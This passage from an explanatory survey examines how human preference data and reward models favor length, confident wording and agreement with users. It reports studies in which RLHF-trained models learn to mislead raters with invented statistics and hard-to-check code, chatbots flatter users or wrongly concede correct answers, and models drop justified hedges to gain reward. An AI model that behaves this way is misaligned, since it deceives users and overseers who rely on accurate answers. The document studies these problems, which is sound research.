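Some of that error may come from the training data. In the sample, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The people who judged the rewritten pairs liked jargon less. They also worked under stricter conditions, since they had to justify each choice in writing and the researchers warned that they would not accept careless work. The reward models may have learned one group's preferences and then been evaluated against another's.

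Singhal and colleagues found one way a reward model can actually exaggerate raters' preference for longer answers. They tracked their reward models' confidence in each comparison during training. Confidence was very low on most comparisons, so a small number of easy ones may have had a large influence. Raters had usually preferred the longer answer in those easy comparisons. When the models were confident and wrong, they had almost always favored the longer answer. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question reached 0.72, although raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

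To correct their reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to add the unwanted feature, then trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but by only 3.4 on length. On list formatting it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preferences and the correction moved them away. A developer should find out whether people share a preference before training it out of the reward model, unless the guidelines forbid the feature.

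### Whether longer answers are better

Raters often have good reason to prefer longer answers. For example, a complete list of a drug's side effects is longer than an incomplete one. Ordinary preference data doesn't show whether a rater likes completeness or length, because either preference leads to choosing the longer answer.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that can separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, although the graders it tested were models, not people. In some pairs, one answer is padded with filler, and in others, one answer is cut off before the end. A grader that rewards only length prefers the longer answer in both cases, while one that rewards quality prefers the complete answer but gives no credit for filler. Three of the five graders favored filler, but they also chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Anthropic's Claude slightly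 favored answers without filler and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

Reward models differ just as much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. A model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the right answer 84% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 50% when it was the shorter one. The other four did better when the right answer was shorter. One of them scored 81% in that case and 56% when the right answer was longer. A correction inside the models that removed their reliance on length raised the 56% to 76% and left the 81% almost unchanged. The same correction lowered the DeBERTa model's 84% to 47%, about the level of guessing, so on these problems it had apparently relied almost entirely on length.

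*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), an analysis of older comparisons published by Anthropic, also found that length had little influence on its own. The same was true of other single features, though combinations of features mattered more. Models predicted raters' choices better when given four extra signals: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score rose from below 0.74 to 0.84.

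A small preference for long answers in the data can become a larger one in the chatbot. Under the idealized formula with β = 0.1, a 52% preference for long answers leads the chatbot to give them 69% of the time. But the formula applies only if raters' preference is consistent across questions. If raters like long answers to some questions and short answers to others, a good reward model can learn when each is appropriate, and the average preference is then a poor guide to what the chatbot will do.

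### What the corrections achieve

The simplest correction is to change the evaluation and leave the training as it is. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often one chatbot would beat another if their answers were equally long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that this brought the verdicts of model graders closer to the Chatbot Arena ranking, which suggests that the graders had favored length even more than Arena voters did. Because the voters also like long answers, the agreement doesn't prove that the corrected score measures quality.

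Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the data by removing comparisons until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This worked better than expected on Stack, where the chatbot's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and judges preferred them to the normally trained chatbot's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, and on RLCD the reward model still favored length almost as strongly as before. The method seems to work only where the data contain something other than length that a reward model can easily learn.

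NVIDIA tried to separate length from quality in its HelpSteer2 dataset by having raters score each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can train a reward model to predict all five scores and then give verbosity a low or negative weight. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared such a model with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 93.0 against 92.4. It was also simpler to use because nobody had to choose the weights.

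A separate verbosity scale doesn't stop length from influencing the helpfulness score. A rater who mistakes length for effort may give a padded answer a high score on both scales. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better answer, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two models would lead to shorter answers.

How NVIDIA processed its comparisons may matter more. Three to five raters judged each pair, and NVIDIA averaged the three most similar judgments. It dropped pairs where these judgments were far apart, and also the 22% of pairs where the average rounded to zero. If two raters slightly prefer the short answer, as the guideline asks them to do when answers are tied, and a third slightly prefers the long one, the pair is dropped from the training data. The length rule therefore affects the reward model mainly through pairs where raters agree on how to apply it.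 When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs, though the figures don't show how often length decided it.

A developer can also subtract points for length during the last stage of training. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not improve on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, it improved and answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but judges preferred the normally trained chatbot 56% of the time.

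Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write the answer itself. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers conclude that, once length was penalized, training pushed the model toward confident wording, another surface feature that reward models favor. The penalty may also have discouraged hedging more directly, since hedges add words.

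Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out a shift of this kind. Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, where the targeted bias has disappeared by design. The side effects appear only in the answers a chatbot writes after training on the corrected reward, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking those answers for changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together.

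## Confident wording and errors that raters miss

When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, their model expressed more confidence and got more facts wrong. Labeling guidelines require truthfulness and rarely confidence, but a rater may pick the more confident of two answers, sincerely believing it is the more truthful one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that PRISM participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average. But tone, like length, is much easier to judge than accuracy.

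### The same models in different tones

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different kinds of error affect raters' overall scores. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

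That result covers only the errors that crowdworkers noticed. To see what they missed, the researchers had five models respond under separate instructions to use a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" tone, an authoritative and persuasive tone, very simple language, or very complex language. New crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors. Their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, though the pay works out to less than three minutes of work for a typical pair of answers. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

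| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the reverse order of the researchers. The cautious answers had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers marked them as the least accurate. If every error they marked was real, they caught about one in five errors in ordinary answers, one in eleven in assertive answers, and more than half in cautious ones. A developer who relied on their marks would conclude that an assertive tone halves the error rate. Whether the language was simple or complex hardly affected how many errors they marked.

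The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three answers, which is weak evidence that an assertive tone makes a model less accurate. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much too large to explain this way, though Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

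Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but the correlation doesn't show whether raters liked the tone or better answers tend to sound more assured. At the same quality score, Llama 2, the one model the researchers describe as trained with standard RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this finding preliminary.

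### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar bias in preference data. They searched four open datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's, for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" and for hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps". Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to favor them. Hedges were also more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones.

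An AI's answer can sound confident without any expression of certainty. In an experiment by the same team, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened with an expression of certainty or a plain "The answer is". When the opening expressed uncertainty, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

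Distrusting hedges is often reasonable. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on four-option questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind and exactly one is right. If the answers are independent, choosing the confident one is correct about 71% of the time. But once a developer trains on such choices, the model can earn the same reward by dropping the hedge without learning the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested hedged more often than they expressed certainty before RLHF, and expressed certainty more often than they hedged after it.

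They also tested a reward model trained on these datasets. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement should therefore beat a hedge 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters had. However, the researchers scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, so the test may exaggerate the reward model's preference for plain statements in complete answers.

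*One Bias After Another* has better evidence on this point, because the researchers compared complete answers. On school mathematics problems, four reward models scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 25% to 47% of pairs. A correction inside the models raised this to 51% to 78%. Lamparth and colleagues assumed a similar bias in their own reward model but didn't test for it.

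Guidelines can also lead to unnecessary hedging. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, and the model hedged even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

### Wrong answers that win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a model's errors harder to catch, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

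For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that raters check programs similarly, with two or three simple tests.

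Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Before and after RLHF | Reading, earlier judgments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
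| Raters' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first reading experiment, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would have required well over 1,000 words a minute, so most raters could only skim for the evidence the argument cited.

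The raters' comments help explain how the trained models won approval. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for both answers at once or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued for one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations that raters found convincing. The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than before, which made faults harder to spot by reading the code. These programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

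Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether it had. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

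They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the Arena reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain seems to have come from access to the full passage. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

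According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing information as a deliberate feature, since people judging long texts also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions it. The experiment is still useful evidence about judges who can't check an answer, such as a person with three minutes for a 5,000-token passage. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

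### What a clearer guideline can change

A guideline that tells raters to put truth first can't help much when they don't see the errors. Suppose one answer is right but hedged, and the other is wrong but confident. A rater notices the error with probability q, and then always picks the right answer, as the guideline demands. If the rater misses the error, the answers look equally accurate, and the rater picks the confident one with probability s. The right answer wins with probability

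q + (1 − q)(1 − s)

In Hosking's experiment, crowdworkers caught at most about one in eleven errors in assertive answers. Assume that raters catch errors at that rate (q = 1/11) and that those who miss the error prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time (s = 60%). The right answer then wins 45% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer earns 0.18 more reward, even though every rater followed the guideline.

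A better guideline could tell raters to ignore tone, which would bring s down to 50%. The right answer would then win 55% of the time and lead by 0.18. If raters still preferred confident answers but had the time and knowledge to notice half of the errors, the right answer would win 70% of the time and lead by 0.85. A guideline can remove the advantage of a confident tone, but raters still have to guess when they miss an error.

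Hosking and colleagues also found that raters who had just used a checklist to check answers for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. The checklist seems to have made them weigh errors more heavily, but they had found these errors themselves, so the result doesn't show that they found more.

Raters also struggled to judge accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer next to the wrong prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, although the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They may have formed a poor impression of the answer and then assumed it contained errors.

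### Experts, tools and critiques

Hosking and colleagues hoped that a selected, trained and well-motivated group of raters would reduce the problem. Wen's raters came close to this. The researchers had trained them on sample tasks, dropped the careless ones and paid bonuses for accuracy, yet the raters accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Even raters who knew Python missed faults that showed up only in cases nobody thought to test.

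The benchmark's full set of tests caught errors the programmers missed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy improved on both tasks, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to mark themselves as unsure. A developer can reward correctness this way where a program or an answer key can check the answers. There is no answer key for whether a patient should change medication, and an expert rater needs time to look up the evidence.

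A language model can look up some facts for raters, but they may trust it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help with fact-checking. When raters saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the items the model had got wrong than they would have alone. Showing them a debate, or search results without a verdict, didn't have this effect, but it didn't help on the other items either, possibly because raters ignored it. Such help makes raters more accurate only to the extent that the model is right where they would have been wrong.

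*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation in a model-written critique may simply defer to it. One alternative it describes is to collect judgments from people and models separately and combine them. That avoids deference, though it won't help with errors that both miss.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Grading against a known correct answer can still reward false confidence. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that is 10% sure of its answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who train or select models by such scores have a reason to prefer models that guess.

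In this case a better rule does help. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is above zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the model should always guess. With λ = 1, which the researchers suggest for homework help, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. For medical diagnosis they suggest λ = 100, which raises the threshold to about 99%. The rule works because the grader knows which answers are wrong. A human rater who used the rule but missed most of the errors would rarely apply the penalty, and would still reward confident guessing.

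Rewarding caution can also go too far. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write image captions, in which a language model judges the claims in each caption. A model could try to game this judge by hedging everything, so the researchers multiply the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

Here n is the number of hedges that a program finds, f is the number allowed before the penalty applies, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A typical caption of 150 to 300 words is allowed one to three hedges. The program only counts phrases, so it can't tell whether a particular doubt is justified.

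### Hedging in current models

Recent tests suggest that models often don't express doubt where it would help. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that the strength of most models' hedges is a poor guide to how likely their answers are to be wrong, unless the models are prompted or trained to do better. Readers also differ considerably in how much doubt they think the same phrase expresses.

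In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers sounded assertive, so most errors were worded neutrally. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but wording was still a weak way to tell right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 where guessing would score 0.5.

Whether confident wording still wins approval depends partly on how closely hedges track errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected statements from an AI partner. When the researchers hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

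In another version, the AI hedged according to an estimate of its own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged statements were errors. With the hedges, acceptance of these errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the mistakenly hedged correct statements fell from 87% to 49%. These differences weren't statistically significant. Taken at face value, they mean that of every 100 statements the AI hedged, people would accept about 43 with the hedges and about 66 if the hedges were removed. A developer who trained on that acceptance would reward the AI for dropping its hedges, including the 69% that were justified.

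## Agreement with the user in preference data

A rater can easily see whether an answer agrees with the user, often without knowing whether the user is right. Labeling guidelines rarely list agreement itself as a criterion, and Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. A 2023 audit still found that workers leaned toward answers that matched the user's views. A larger 2026 audit examined how often such agreement was warranted and concluded that the problem is smaller and more local than the earlier work implied.

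### What predicted choices in Anthropic's data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five finished chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Asked to comment on an argument about why the sun looks white from space, Claude 2 called it strong when the user claimed to like it, but found a flawed premise in the same text when the user claimed to dislike it. When a chatbot answered a question correctly and the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it often apologized. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

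All five chatbots had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers turned to the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the features make up the difference in reward:

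P(A over B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the raters' choices imply for that feature. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, close to the 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature had a large effect. An answer with more of one feature that equaled its rival on the rest would win at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. The true effects may be slightly larger than estimated, because the statistical method assumes in advance that they are close to zero, which pulls the estimates toward 50%.

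The agreement feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, a lentil stew matches their preferences better than a roast. A correct answer also matches the user's beliefs when the user is right. The regression shows that crowdworkers rewarded agreement, but not how much of that agreement was sycophantic.

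### Well-written falsehoods

To isolate harmful agreement, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the beliefs that Georgia produces the most peaches in the US and that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies to each: a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. To make the persuasive reply convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

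Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction 95% of the time, but the short correction gave no details and the sycophantic reply was the best of thousands. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. These were the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, so part of the 45% may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

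Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic replies didn't flatter them. They also had no internet access. Their mistakes therefore resemble those of Wen's raters, who accepted wrong answers because they couldn't check them. Raters can prefer sycophantic answers for this reason even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Adding more raters of the same type would help only where most of them can tell which reply is true.

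### What optimization did to sycophancy

Under the idealized formula for RLHF with β = 0.1, a 56% lean would take a model from an even split to giving the favored type of answer 92% of the time. Sharma and colleagues tested what happens in practice and found mixed results.

They measured three kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, a chatbot's comments on a text follow the user's stated opinion of it. In answer sycophancy, its accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In mimicry sycophancy, it repeats a user's mistake, in this case attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

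In one experiment, an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and Claude 2's reward model picked the best. Choosing from more answers reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. When the researchers added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from agreeable ones to some extent, but by default it gave the difference too little weight.

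A harsher version used 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge that always chose a truthful answer when one was available would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model passed over an available truthful answer.

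Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In an older model trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Both models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, but it remained.

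### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They applied this definition to three sets of preference data: Anthropic's published comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected in five countries. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

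A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labeled each claim with terms such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It also rated each answer's agreeability from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). Suppose a user writes that turmeric cures arthritis and asks for a recipe. An answer that disputes the claim before giving the recipe would score 0 or 1. One that gives the recipe without comment would score about 4, because it omits a relevant concern, and one that praises the cure would score 6.

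The main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher on this scale minus the share in which it scored lower. If raters judge ten pairs and the chosen answer is more agreeable in four, equally agreeable in three and less agreeable in three, the margin is 40% − 30%, or +10 points. The margin does not show how far apart the scores are. It also does not account for whether the user was right, so raters who reward agreement with true claims can produce the same margin as raters who reward flattery.

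For that reason the researchers also flagged answers that agreed when they shouldn't have and answers that pushed back against a claim that deserved support. The table gives the results for all pairs. Community Alignment offered four answers at a time, so the researchers paired the chosen answer with each of the other three.

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
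| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the chosen answer agreed wrongly | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed wrongly | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Only the chosen answer pushed back wrongly | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
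| Only the rejected answer pushed back wrongly | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chosen and rejected answers differ on wrong agreement by only 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in the Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also avoided answers that wrongly pushed back, and in the Arena this difference was about twice as large as the one for wrong agreement. Much of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when one is right.

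However, the margins are small partly because the two answers rarely differed in whether they wrongly agreed with the user. In 85% of Anthropic's pairs, both answers did or neither did, so those pairs give a reward model no information about wrong agreement. In the remaining pairs, workers chose the wrongly agreeing answer about 58% of the time, compared with 55% for the Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 58% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.32. That is close to the 0.41 for length in the earlier example, and training can make a difference that size matter.

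The wrongly agreeing answers may have won because they were longer or better written. Sharma's regression was meant to control for such differences, but these counts don't. The grader also flags too many answers. On 299 answers that three of the researchers labeled, it matched the majority 92% of the time, and in all 24 disagreements it flagged an answer the majority found acceptable. Some of the agreement that raters chose and the grader marked as wrong was therefore probably fine.

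Changing the grader changes the size of the margins somewhat but mostly keeps their order. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader instead, the margin was +7.1 for Anthropic, +10.2 for the Arena and +1.5 for Community Alignment. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the margins were +9.2, +9.2 and +3.4, respectively. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, including ties, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. If the grading errors are unrelated to raters' choices, they shrink the margins, so the real margins may be larger.

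### Where the lean is strongest

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. The next table shows some of the margins, in points.

| The user's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
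| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Claims about morals and relationships include a user's view of a quarrel. In an example from the researchers, a landlord ignored black mold for months, a child fell ill, and the parent now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. A sycophantic answer describes the plan as sharing what happened. A better answer expresses sympathy and then distinguishes an honest review from fake ones.

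On invalid claims of this type, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, more than on any other type in the table. Anthropic's workers favored it by only 3.4 points, far below their overall margin, and in Community Alignment the margin was −2.3. The researchers report margins for every group of more than 100 pairs but do not give the size of most groups. In a group of about 100 pairs, chance alone could shift the margin by about 13 points either way. The −2.3 is therefore compatible with no effect, but the gap of almost 26 points between Arena and Community Alignment is probably real.

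Arena voters didn't always reward agreement. The grader also judged how open each user seemed to criticism. The Arena margin was +21.8 when users seemed closed to criticism and their claim was valid. It was −3.5 when they invited criticism and their claim was invalid, so voters in that group slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This is roughly what we should expect, because the person who writes the prompt in the Arena also casts the vote. Users who want to hear that they are right tend to vote for the answer that tells them so, unlike users who want to know whether they are right.

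### Why Community Alignment differs

The instructions given to raters do not explain how much each dataset rewarded agreement with the user. Anthropic's guidelines asked for honesty, yet its dataset rewarded agreement most. Community Alignment rewarded it least, although its raters were told to give only their personal opinion, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes. That instruction seems to invite flattery, since it appeals to taste and leaves out honesty. The Arena, which had no detailed guideline, fell in between.

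The instructions may still matter, because almost everything else differed too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's raters judged answers through a more "value-sensitive frame" than Arena voters did. This is plausible for a project about diverse values, but nobody has tested it, and it is somewhat at odds with an instruction to give personal opinions.

The way the project generated its answers probably helps explain why 70% of its pairs tied on agreeability, against 40% in Anthropic's data. Zhang and colleagues wanted to learn how people's values differ, and found that chatbots usually offer answers with much the same values. So for the first turn of each conversation, they asked a model to write three answers together that represented diverse values, and added an ordinary answer as the fourth. If a user is struggling with a loss, one answer may offer religious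 comfort and another may say that healing takes time. These answers differ in values but are equally supportive.

When the two answers differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and the Arena, but 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If Community Alignment had had the same 59% rate and just as many ties, its margin would have been about 5 points. By this rough calculation, its many ties reduce the margin from around 10 points to 5, and its raters' weaker preference for agreeable answers reduces it from 5 to 1.5.

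The researchers also report that the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of cases. This low figure means little as evidence against a preference for agreement unless we know how often a set had a single most agreeable answer. If about a fifth of the sets did, raters who ignored agreement entirely would also choose that answer in about 5.3% of cases.

Differences in topic could explain some of Community Alignment's weaker lean toward agreement. Conversations about how users see themselves make up 37% of it, compared with 13% of Anthropic's data and 10% of the Arena's, and it has fewer conversations about facts. But the margin is also smaller within the same topic. On valid factual claims, it is +4.1, compared with more than +14 in the other two datasets.

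Nationality and language don't seem to be the cause either. Two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, yet the margin in the English part of the audited data is only +0.7. American raters chose the less agreeable answer more often on contested claims about the user, with a margin of −14.2. Their margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and only +3.4 on valid ones, but that difference is mostly because more of the valid pairs tied. Where the answers differed, Americans chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time when the claim was false and 59% when it was true. So even the dataset with the weakest overall lean contains a group of choices in which raters favored agreement with false claims about as often as with true ones. This group has only 375 pairs, taken from about 125 choices, so it is suggestive at best.

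Zhang and colleagues also managed their raters more closely than the Arena could. They paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, trained everyone first, ran attention tests, and had people check the written reasons that raters gave for many of their choices. A rater who has to justify a choice may be embarrassed to write "it agreed with me." Bharadwaj's raters also had to justify their choices, and they cared less for jargon than the raters behind the training data did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of giving reasons.

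The rater's role is another possible explanation, but no one has tested it. Community Alignment's raters judged some conversations that opened with a prompt Zhang's team had chosen, and others that the raters started themselves. When someone else chose the prompt, the answer doesn't agree or disagree with the rater. Comparing the two kinds of conversation would show whether people reward agreement mainly when the answer agrees with them.

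### Users who receive the agreement themselves

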